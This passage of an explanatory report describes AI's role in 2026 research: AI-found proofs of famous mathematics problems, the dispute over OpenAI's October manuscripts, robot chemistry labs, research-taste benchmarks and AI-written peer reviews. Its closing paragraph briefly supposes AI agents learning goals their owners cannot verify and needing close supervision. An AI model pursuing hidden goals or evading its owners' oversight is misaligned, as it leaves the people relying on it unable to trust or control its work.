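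The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later the staff collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

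Like the head of a laboratory, OpenAI's staff picked the problem, divided up the work and noticed which approach was going well. According to the company, the mathematical ideas they passed around came from the agents.

That account is in dispute. The rumor turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped train its models. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's solution to the full problem used a method similar to theirs. If the central idea came from Alpöge and Buckmaster, the agents finished a human project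 rather than their own, though finishing it was still far from routine.

### The October papers

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families. A family might contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. People contributed much less to these manuscripts than to the Navier–Stokes work. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The prompt told the agent to solve the problem even if it was "open". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists a few exceptions to the standard procedure, including the work on the Riemann zeta function.

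The average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But OpenAI had posed around 4,000 problems, and the model solved only about 9%. If each failure also took three hours, the total compute per solved problem was equivalent to about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, which is still less than a working week. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, since they would show what the model can't yet do.

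Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), repeats an estimate that the results included 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely any fast method can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. Another was a faster way to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about $n^3$ steps for tables with $n$ rows and columns. The previous record was about $n^{2.37}$, and the new one is $n^{2.25}$. Ignoring constant factors, the new method would take about a fifth as many steps as the previous record for tables with a million rows, but nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice.

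The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs, bringing the total withdrawn or revised to 17 of 722, or about 2.4%. In late November Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals.

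A low count could mean that the papers are nearly all correct or that few people have read them closely. Mowshowitz leans toward the first explanation, because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake. Sutherland expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. This doubt doesn't apply to the results with Lean proofs, and none of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported Lean proofs for 127 of the solved problems on the day of release, about a third, and Infobae later reported them for 42% of the main results.

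### Working with one mathematician

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. One of the October papers proved the weaker result that a strip of fixed width contains no zeros. Until then, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a region that became thinner further up.

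On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had worked on with Claude for about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge directed the search toward certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and that Claude's part grew over time. Alpöge says that Claude far surpassed him in the last stages. He doesn't yet understand all of the proof.

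The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it, but the Lean community's software had confirmed every step by the next day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that AI might help produce a proof in 2050. Mathematicians are also checking a different proof, in a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared privately months earlier.

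A specialist steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis, which was not the case for most of the October papers. That makes it look more like enhancement, although Alpöge's experience shows how quickly the person in charge can fall behind.

### Why did mathematics come first?

Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof. Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of human checking to hold AI back in most other work. With a formal proof, a person only has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the intended one. For the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools did part of this check by comparing Alpöge's statement with the one in Lean's standard library, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Automatic checking also helps with training, since an AI company can have a model attempt millions of proofs and reward the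 ones that pass.

Mathematicians also don't need a laboratory. An agent working on a theorem can test an idea as soon as it has one, and OpenAI didn't need anyone's approval to start on the 4,000 problems. Mathematicians had already written down thousands of precise questions that AI could try.

These advantages make mathematics a poor guide to how soon AI might take over research that lacks them. They also help only with checking whether a proof is correct. Lean can't check whether a theorem is interesting or whether anyone will learn from it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 of the October manuscripts in his specialty and thought only seven were relevant.

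### How mathematicians responded

Mathematicians began organizing before the most famous results arrived. The Leiden Declaration grew out of a conference in September 2025, and the blog post *End of Civilization News* (2026) reported its release in June. The declaration lists values of mathematical research worth preserving and the threats to each, then advises individuals, mathematical organizations, policymakers and AI companies. It doesn't describe what mathematics should look like if AI becomes better at all of it.

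The response to Navier–Stokes was angrier. In a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Hugo Duminil-Copin and 27 other winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous open problems to test their models. More than 8,000 researchers have endorsed the statement. The companies want answers, but mathematicians value a hard problem largely for the techniques and questions that people come up with while working on it. Mint gives the example of imaginary numbers, which seemed useless in the sixteenth century and now underpin electrical engineering. If AI supplies the answer without new ideas that people can use, it ends a line of research and mathematicians gain little in return.

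Mathematicians have careers to protect, so they have a personal stake in their objection. Their argument also depends on AI's proofs containing few ideas that people can use, and whether that's true will become clearer as mathematicians study the proofs. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that the October proof about the zeta function used many things people had already toyed with but hadn't put together. But his first impression of the Riemann proof was that it was completely different.

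OpenAI responded to the criticism by consulting an independent advisory group of nine mathematicians about how to release the October results, and it promised to pay for workshops on understanding them. But it didn't follow the group's recommendation to publish the prompts. The group had said in September that it did not endorse testing closed models on hard open problems, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. After the release, the Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

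Jeremy Avigad, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Understanding AI in the summer that younger mathematicians tend to worry more than senior ones about where the field is going, because their jobs are less secure.

Their worry is reasonable even if universities keep hiring. Supervisors usually start students on problems that are open but not too hard, and AI can now solve many of those. Mathematics may therefore have the problem that Catalini and colleagues describe in firms, where AI takes over the work that turns beginners into experts.

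### Is the real product human understanding?

Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the winners' press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do very soon. Yu Deng, who also won the medal that year, expects people to keep inventing theories while AI fills in technical details. Deng says mathematicians will change what they count as a detail as AI improves.

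For decades, mathematicians have stopped calling a calculation research once a machine could do it. They can keep doing this only while there is something harder that AI can't do. Many now think that this is theory-building, the invention of new definitions and frameworks. Tsimerman points out that people said the same about research mathematics once AI could do contest problems. His argument has held up well since July, but it relies on a trend and doesn't prove that AI can invent theories.

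Another reply, which would hold even if Tsimerman is right, is that mathematicians' real work is to find ways for people to understand mathematics. The mathematician William Thurston argued this in a 1994 essay, drawing on his own experience. Early in his career, he quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but explained the ideas behind them less well. Other mathematicians left the field, and research in it mostly stopped. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, fears that mathematics as a whole could end up the same way, with a vastly larger literature and no community of people who understand it.

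The October papers give this fear some support. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who couldn't follow the paper that solved one of his favorite problems. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, an expert on Navier–Stokes, called OpenAI's 166-page proof "a bit of a Frankenstein". If understanding is the product of mathematics, AI had produced much less of it by December than the number of theorems suggests.

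There is also evidence on the other side. Sawin took the model's construction in May and quickly improved it, and Mint found one or two cases of researchers building on OpenAI's later results. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides to explain them. He thinks mathematicians would be thrilled and would start asking questions immediately. Thurston's work on foliations lacked such guides, and AI's explanations are still poor, though that could change quickly.

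Mathematicians haven't usually rewarded understanding alone. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said of the October zeta result that a person who proved it would instantly win a Fields Medal. Tao's explanation is that the goals of mathematics used to go together, so nobody had to choose between them. People who solved a hard problem usually understood it and could teach others. Now that AI has separated these goals, it's fair for mathematicians to say which they care about most.

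But even if they are right about their values, this doesn't make people the main producers. Thurston produced his theorems even though few others understood them. And if AI finds a proof and explains it well, a person who follows the explanation is like a student, gaining understanding without producing new mathematics. People could still find mathematics worth doing for the sake of understanding, just as they still play chess, while AI produced nearly all the new results.

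It is less clear whether anyone would pay for mathematical understanding. An engineer who uses a faster algorithm doesn't need to understand why it works. *Understanding AI* reports that a recent White House document argued for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. For a long time, mathematicians could justify their funding by pointing to the theorems they proved. Those who value understanding may now have to persuade governments that it is worth funding.

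### Who produced the mathematics of 2026?

People chose most of the problems, but sometimes AI companies made the choice instead of mathematicians. The companies took open questions from lists that universities and their mathematicians had written, and decided which ones to attack and when, partly to outdo each other. AI models may now be starting to choose problems too. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the October questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect the model generated some of them. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked.

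AI did most of the other tasks. It found the proofs, wrote them up and, for many results, translated them into Lean so that software could check them. People still have to check the proofs that weren't translated.

The users are harder to identify. Aaronson knew of no practical use for the October results, and few mathematicians had built on them. AI has been the quickest user so far. OpenAI's agents used the Euler solution to solve Navier–Stokes, and one October paper combined with the new zeta result to address the central part of a 1927 conjecture about prime numbers. So a result can be useful for further research before anyone understands it, at least inside mathematics. This weakens the argument that slow human understanding will hold AI back. But errors can also spread to later work this way, and two of the three withdrawn papers failed only because they relied on the third.

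Income is a poor measure of mathematical output because hardly anyone pays for theorems. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the Millennium Prize, and the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge can receive one.

The removal test gives a clearer answer here than it did for the imaginary research group. Without AI, mathematicians would have kept proving theorems at roughly the pace of 2025. They might still have reached some of the famous results, since Buckmaster and Alpöge were close behind OpenAI and Masullo's draft may prove correct, though Alpöge is an imperfect example because he works for an AI company. But they would not have solved hundreds of long-standing problems in one autumn. After the October release, Will Depue asked two AI models to rank the most important mathematical discoveries of the past three years. 87% of the top 100 chosen by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came from AI. This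 is rough evidence because an AI model was ranking AI's work, but no human panel has produced a better ranking.

The models learned from centuries of mathematicians' work and would not exist in their present form without it. Even if mathematicians had stopped working in September 2026, OpenAI's model could still have attempted its 4,000 problems. The immediate losses would have been in checking the papers without Lean proofs, explaining the results and training new mathematicians. The longer-term loss would depend on whether AI can pose questions as good as those mathematicians had already posed.

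By the autumn of 2026, AI was therefore probably the main producer of solutions to famous open problems. Mathematicians still wrote far more papers than AI did and taught the students, so AI wasn't the main producer of mathematics as a whole. It also hadn't replaced the institutions around the work. OpenAI put its papers on a website for software instead of sending them to journals, but mathematicians still decide, slowly, which results become accepted knowledge. The Clay Institute requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it can't award the Riemann prize before late 2028.

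## Is research outside mathematics going the same way?

A mathematician can check a proof at a desk, but checking a finding in biology usually means repeating an experiment. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that an AI system can't try a huge number of answers in biomedicine, as it can in mathematics, because each test is slow and expensive and even a successful one may answer only part of the question.

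As one would therefore expect, AI has so far taken over less of the laboratory sciences than of mathematics. The research roadmap *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (July 2026) reported no verified case of an AI agent making a genuinely new discovery and confirming it with its own experiments from start to finish. The systems that reasoned most independently still needed people to run the physical experiments. Others synthesized substances with little help, but critics disputed the claims of novelty. The systems that completed the whole cycle alone did so only on computers.

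### Five jobs and when they end

In The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris expects scientists to keep five jobs for a while. He says what would have to happen for each job to end, but doesn't give dates.

| Job | What it involves | When people would lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Choosing questions and allocating resources | When AI knows better than people which questions people want answered |
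| Conceptual refinement | Turning a vague idea into a precise question | When AI is better at this kind of reasoning |
| Experiments | Physical work in the laboratory | When robots are better at it than human hands |
| Validation | Confirming that the evidence supports the conclusion | When readers trust AI more than people to separate truth from hype |
| Filtration | Picking out the papers worth reading | When readers trust AI more than people to guide them |

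The last two conditions are about trust, so those jobs could end before AI is good at them or continue long after it is.

Harris compares scientists to textile workers in the Industrial Revolution. Machines took over spinning in the 1760s, and the spinners' fortunes fell. Hand-loom weavers then had decades of high demand and cheap yarn, and new people joined the trade, until power looms arrived in the early 1800s. Harris thinks pure mathematicians may be in the spinners' position, while biologists and other experimental scientists could have a boom like the weavers'. The same effect appears in the growth models, where the last task that needs people becomes the best paid. Harris suggests the boom could last 30 years, 30 months or 30 weeks.

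The weavers prospered because people bought much more cloth once it was cheap. For biologists to prosper in the same way, research budgets would have to grow. Harris thinks they could, if it becomes possible to treat previously untreatable diseases.

### Who picks the question?

In most AI research systems, a person still supplies the question. OpenAI left more of the question open in a chemistry project in the spring of 2026. *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company connected its model GPT-5.4 to Maria, an AI system with its own robot laboratory at the startup Molecule.one, and asked it to improve one of several important types of reaction.

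The combined system wrote and ranked thousands of proposals. Chemists read the highest-ranked ones and chose four to test. The most promising concerned Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that forms a kind of chemical bond common in medicines. GPT-5.4 had identified that the reaction works badly for one useful family of molecules, the primary sulfonamides, and suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO. People set a broad goal and chose which proposals to test, while AI found the specific problem and suggested a solution.

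It's hard to say how much the chemists' selection added. Three of the four proposals they chose held up in the robot laboratory, but nobody tested the ones the chemists passed over. A removal test would compare the chemists' picks with the four the system ranked highest.

AI safety research provides better evidence on selection. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of research proposals, discuss their disagreements and score the proposals again. *TASTE* estimates that a human expert would agree with the panel on 77% of the 92 pairs in the final test. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that AI doesn't yet share the experts' preferences, but it doesn't show whose preferred projects would have turned out better.

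Conceptual refinement is harder to measure. Harris gives the example of neuroscience, where simple terms such as "encoding" and "activity" have several definitions, and the answer to a question can change with the definition. He thinks current AI can help clarify such terms but is not yet as good at it as people.

### Discoveries that need only a computer

*The more you automate, the less you see* compares seven AI systems that do research by whether they generate hypotheses, run experiments, write papers and review them. Only the original version of The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, does all four. It can do this because it works only on machine learning, where an experiment is a computer program.

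Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, works across many fields but only on data that people have already collected. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). It then runs for up to 12 hours, with some agents analyzing the data and others searching the literature. A shared record of what they have learned, which Edison calls a world model, determines what they do next. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

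In one test, Kosmos received measurements from the brains of mice whose bodies had been cooled, which protects against brain injury. It had to explain the protection without seeing the original team's unpublished analysis. It reached the same conclusion as the team, that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also tried to rule out a rival explanation but couldn't, because the data showed the amount of each chemical at one moment, not how fast the amounts were changing. An agent can't get past this point unless it can order another experiment.

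Mitchener and colleagues report seven discoveries made with Kosmos. Three reproduced results that people had already found, and they consider the other four new. Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that one long run did the equivalent of about six months of their own research. Edison calculated 4.1 months, assuming 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis. Reading accounts for more than half of that time, and few scientists would read 1,500 papers for one project, so the figure is a better measure of how much work Kosmos did than of how much it discovered.

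Its accuracy matters more. Outside scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports and found 79.4% of them correct. The rate was above 80% for statements based on a data analysis or on published papers, but only 57.9% for statements that combined the two into an interpretation. The last figure is rough, because the percentages work out to only 11 correct out of 19 such statements. Still, most readers go to a paper for its interpretation. These results are from 2025, and newer models may do better.

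### Discoveries that someone tested in a laboratory

Several earlier systems produced ideas that later succeeded in laboratory tests. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* lists antibody fragments against the coronavirus, designed by a "virtual laboratory" of AI agents, and new uses for existing drugs, proposed by Google's Co-Scientist. The research organization FutureHouse built Robin, a system that searches the literature, proposes hypotheses and analyzes the resulting data. Robin's drug candidate for an eye disease passed follow-up laboratory tests. People did the physical work, and *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes Robin, Co-Scientist and The AI Scientist as still working under expert oversight.

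Robot laboratories, an idea about twenty years old, take over some of that physical work. Ross King's robot Adam chose and ran its own experiments on yeast genes, and King considers it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way. A later robot, Eve, looked for drugs and used the results of each round to choose the next. If Adam's findings count as new knowledge, the roadmap's claim that no system has completed the whole cycle is too strong. But Adam worked on a narrow kind of question, with hypotheses expressed in formal logic, and couldn't have moved on to chemistry.

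King's group has since added large language models to Eve. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the updated system identifies questions about yeast, recommends experiments to answer them and revises its ideas based on the results. This is close to the full research cycle. Although its developers had an incentive to present it that way, they expect such systems to augment scientists for now rather than replace them.

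The two projects with Maria are the best documented of 2026. In the OpenAI project, the robots ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. A chemist running three reactions every working day would need about 13 years to run that many. With TEMPO, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. After analyzing the first round, the system proposed a second, which showed that a much cheaper relative of TEMPO worked nearly as well.

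These figures came from tiny volumes of liquid, which can give misleading results, so chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand at a normal scale. The yield improved in 11 of them and more than doubled in eight. Four outside chemists judged the result new enough to publish. In R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, Molecule.one's chief executive called the use of TEMPO in this reaction "underexplored", which suggests that the idea extended existing chemistry and wasn't a complete surprise.

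In October, Molecule.one repeated the exercise with Google's Gemini 4. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, the system took three days to come up with an idea and a detailed plan. The proposed reaction would remove a single nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks in one container. Maria then planned 384 experiments, chemists made some adjustments, and the robots ran the experiments.

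Almost none of the first experiments worked. The chemists found that two ingredients present in nearly every experiment were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI had foreseen. One experiment had happened to leave out one of the two, and it succeeded. People and AI used that clue to plan a new round, in which 37 of 96 reactions worked. In the final version, six of seven worked. Inc. Russia reports that the team made 52 compounds this way, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogs.

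Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that the whole project took 31 days. The OpenAI project took three months, but the reactions were different, so the comparison is only a hint of how fast the work is speeding up. Both accounts come from companies that sell the technology, and independent laboratories still have to repeat the results.

AI did most of the tasks in both projects, but the October project might well have failed if the chemists had left after the first 384 experiments. Harris's third job also includes more than handling test tubes, since for now people still have to repair the robots. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes robot laboratories that run around the clock while graduate students repair them remotely.

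### AI research comes second

AI research is closer to mathematics than chemistry is, because an agent can write an experiment as a program, run it and read the score without any lab work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led more than a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August, and OpenAI also reports that agents do a large part of its research.

Coding is the part of research that AI companies have handed over to AI most readily. But the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to who produces the research, just as saved changes to code were a poor guide to finished software, because someone still has to decide which programs are worth running.

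Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tried to measure that skill separately. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they test the last two. The same AI agent did all the coding for both human experts and AI models. The researcher describes an experiment in words. The agent builds it, runs it on a single chip and reports the results, and the researcher decides what to try next.

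The eight tasks include choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist malicious prompts. Each attempt gets at most 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, paid them to read up on their topic for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model's score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a result divided by the time the model needed to match it. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2.

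Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that.

The quality of the models' final results after 40 hours has improved far more slowly, doubling only every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. The two trends are consistent because progress on a task usually slows over time, so a slightly better model can match an expert's final result many hours earlier. This greatly benefits companies that want known kinds of improvement sooner, but is less useful to those that want results nobody could reach before.

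Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the submissions by how new their methods were. None of these, nor any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, contained a component that was absent from the existing literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Most of their submissions, like most of the better AI ones, combined published methods. The test therefore gives no reason to think that the experts were more capable of original work than the models, though 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to show that ability.

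The experts did check their results more carefully. In the strongest human attempts, the researcher first measured how much the score varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 often failed at validation, Harris's fourth job. It rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result would hold, even though this is the one field where repeating an experiment takes a single instruction.

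TasteVal also bears on Patel's dispute with Cindy Wu over whether AI research has a measure of progress that AI can't game. In the standard tasks, the researcher sees a score that predicts the final result well. Jaffe and Sherburn hid that score in four of the tasks and told two models only that it existed. The models' efficiency relative to experts who could still see the score fell by about half, to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to replace the missing score. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. But a loss of half would set the models back less than a year on their recent trend, which is a smaller obstacle than Wu's objection suggests.

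The experts had to design and interpret their experiments without AI, so TasteVal shows that a model can outdo an unaided expert at these tasks, but not that it can outdo an expert who uses a model. If an expert and a model together do better than the model alone, AI companies have a reason to keep the expert. That comparison would be better evidence about enhancement and replacement than the 2.3 is. A model with more taste than the researchers it works with could still be working on a problem that they chose.

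### Reviews that nobody wrote

More research means more papers to judge, and journals were already struggling. Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, notes that submissions to the three major machine learning conferences grew several-fold in the past decade. Well before language models, experiments had also shown that reviewers of the same paper often reached different verdicts.

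AI helps authors write more papers and helps reviewers get through them. An estimated 6.5% to 16.9% of reviews at recent AI conferences contained substantial text that AI had written or changed, and the share has probably grown since. If a conference receives twice as many papers but has the same number of reviewers, each reviewer must spend twice as long reviewing, spend half as long on each paper, or let AI do part of the reading. Using AI is the easiest of these, and editors can't easily tell who has done it.

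Lovén's main argument responds to the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who had argued that AI makes predictions easy to produce while human judgment about what to do with them stays scarce. Lovén replies that a language model writing a review is predicting what a competent judge would say, so the review reads like judgment but may not be based on any checking. A sentence such as "the statistical analysis is sound" used to be some evidence that a qualified person had looked at the statistics, but a model can now write it whether or not anyone has.

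Journals are more exposed to this than factories are because they produce judgment. A journal whose reviews are no better than text anyone can generate has little left to offer. Lovén thinks the scarce things will then be verified results, reliable records of how researchers obtained them, the legitimacy of the institutions that certify them, and what he calls integration capacity. This last is how much judgment a scientific community will let AI exercise before the community stops trusting its journals and funding panels. He considers it the tightest limit because better software can't raise it. He knows of nobody who measures it systematically, so the idea is plausible but not yet established.

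AI reviewers should be compared with how human reviewers actually perform, which is seldom ideal. Researchers tried to reproduce the articles with open-data badges in one journal issue, and fully succeeded with only one in fourteen. Harris suggests that AI review could become more rigorous than human review, because an agent has time to check all the data and code. Lovén agrees for claims that software can check against the facts, such as whether the numbers match or the citations exist. But he expects AI to help writers as much as reviewers when the question is whether a paper is well argued or important, so neither side would keep an advantage for long.

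Harris thinks filtration may fail first, and the October mathematics papers illustrate why. Even though a computer could check the proofs, mathematicians still had to work out which of the 722 manuscripts were worth reading.

### A thousand agents and one dataset

Experimental science has no equivalent of a formal proof. It relies on statistics, and making analyses easy to run undermines the usual safeguards. Harris warns that thousands of AI agents analyzing one open dataset could produce *p*-hacking on a massive scale. *P*-hacking means trying one analysis after another until something looks significant. The agents could collectively do this without dishonesty, even if each ran a single sensible test and reported it truthfully.

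Suppose that 1,000 agents each test a different idea on the same data, and that ten of the ideas are true. With the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 of the 990 false ideas will pass by chance. If the test detects a real effect 80% of the time, about eight of the true ideas will pass as well. Only about one in seven of the ideas that pass is then true, even though every agent has followed the rules.

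Harris proposes a remedy that machine learning competitions already use. Researchers would explore a public dataset with AI, then test their ideas on a private one that nobody has seen. In the example, two or three of the 50 false ideas would pass the second test, along with six of the eight true ones. About 70% of the remaining discoveries would be real.

This works only if someone limits access to the private data. Agents that could submit ideas repeatedly would eventually find some that passed by luck. A private dataset from the same laboratory would also share any fault in the instruments. Someone therefore has to collect new data and guard them, and existing institutions could usefully do this even if AI does all the analysis.

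### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

The political scientist Henry Farrell describes another possible drawback in Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*. He discusses research by James Evans and colleagues suggesting that AI helps the careers of scientists who use it but narrows the range of topics that science covers. Farrell points out that science depends on institutions to reconcile what is good for a scientist's career with what is good for knowledge, which they do imperfectly at the best of times. AI tends to work best where data are already plentiful, so ambitious scientists have a reason to move to those topics, and if everyone does, the neglected topics become more neglected.

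A reader who works at Google DeepMind replied on Programmable Mutter with evidence from AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes. An independent study funded by DeepMind found that AlphaFold had helped researchers work out the structures of proteins in less-studied areas. DeepMind has an interest in this result, but the study was designed to identify cause and effect, which is hard to do by comparing scientists who use AI with those who don't.

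Both findings may be right, because they concern different kinds of tools. AlphaFold's database covers more than 200 million proteins, so an obscure protein is nearly as easy to look up as a famous one. But a tool that each laboratory has to train on its own data favors topics with large datasets.

AI agents could widen or narrow the range of what researchers study, and nobody has yet shown which effect is larger. Agents make it easier to search places that people rarely look. Harris mentions a neuroscience archive with more than 1,000 datasets, which scientists have used relatively little because each dataset takes so long to learn. Inc. Russia reports that a Canadian historian asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had drawn an unsigned album of 1808. After 22 minutes, it suggested a French aristocrat, partly from a footnote in a 2014 dissertation. The historian then ordered the archival documents and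 found a diary entry that described making one of the drawings. But if most scientists let a few similar models choose their questions, they may end up with similar questions.

### How well does the case for human judgment hold up?

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl argue that people will stay central to science, but their argument depends on judgment remaining hard for AI for about ten years. The results of 2026 support part of this.

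Judging which experiment will be informative now looks like something AI can learn. On TasteVal's tasks, the best model already does it more efficiently than the best of a few experts. GPT-5.4 also picked a problem that chemists agreed was worth solving. When people rescued the chemistry projects, they mostly supplied practical knowledge rather than a sense of what mattered. They steered the OpenAI project away from a solvent that might have reacted with some of the ingredients, and diagnosed the failed reactions in October. An AI system could learn this kind of thing from more experiments, and a robot laboratory runs thousands.

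The case is stronger for judging which questions deserve an answer. When assessing research proposals, AI agreed with experts only slightly more often than chance, and TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem. King, who is more optimistic about automation than most, also thinks people are still better at telling important questions from merely tractable ones. But ten years is a long time to expect this gap to last, since the best models went from well behind the experts on TasteVal to ahead of them in less than a year.

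People might also keep choosing which questions to study because they pay for the research. Patients and taxpayers fund most medical research, and they may want a say in it however well AI could guess their wishes. People would then still direct science, but that would not make them its main producers.

In Agrawal and colleagues' model, making the testing stage ten times as productive makes science as a whole ten times as productive. The chemistry projects look more like a case of weak links. Maria could run 13 years' worth of reactions within three months, but people still had to choose the proposals, prepare the reagents and repeat 14 of the reactions by hand. As AI speeds up the rest, those steps will take up a growing share of each project, and chemists who are good at them should be in demand, as hand-loom weavers were in 1790.

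## Can AI systems run businesses, and does the economy show it?

Profit is one measure of how well an AI system can run a business. Since 2025, AI agents have run vending machines, a gift shop and a café with real money. The vending machines became profitable after a poor start, but the shop and the café lost money in their first months. These businesses are far too small to affect national statistics, which still show an economy that runs mostly on human work.

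### Smaller firms, larger firms or firms without staff?

Coase argued that firms exist because using a market is costly, and this cost also helps determine how large they get. A firm keeps taking on tasks until organizing one more would cost as much as buying it from someone else. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that the costs of using a market are often costs of human labor. If AI agents can do that work cheaply, firms will change what they make themselves and what they buy.

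The direction of the change depends on which costs fall. Suppose a furniture maker needs a catalog that takes $1,000 of work, whoever does it. Buying it adds $300 for finding a designer, bargaining and checking the result. Making it in-house adds $200 for supervising an employee. The table shows what happens if AI agents cut some of these costs by 90%.

| What becomes 90% cheaper | Cost of buying | Cost of making it in-house | Effect on the firm |
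|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,300 | $1,200 | It makes its own catalog |
| Using the market | $1,030 | $1,200 | It buys the catalog and shrinks |
| Supervising | $1,300 | $1,020 | It keeps the work and may take on more |
| Both | $1,030 | $1,020 | Its size hardly matters |
| Both, and the design work itself | $130 | $120 | It needs almost no designers, whatever its size |

A firm's size and its need for staff are therefore separate questions. Cheaper coordination changes which firm employs a designer, but the designer loses the job only if AI can also do the design work.

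Hadfield and Koh see strong reasons for firms to grow. The economist Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the chance of monopoly profits gives every firm a reason to expand without limit, so something must limit their growth. The usual explanations are poor communication and shirking, human problems that Patel expects AI firms to avoid. AI agents can also learn from the data their work produces, so a firm's costs might keep falling as it grows. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which the economy switches suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate in many industries.

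These predictions assume that agents reliably do what their owners want. Hadfield and Koh themselves stress that developers can't be sure what goals an agent has learned. If owners have to watch their agents closely, supervision stays expensive and firms have less reason to grow.

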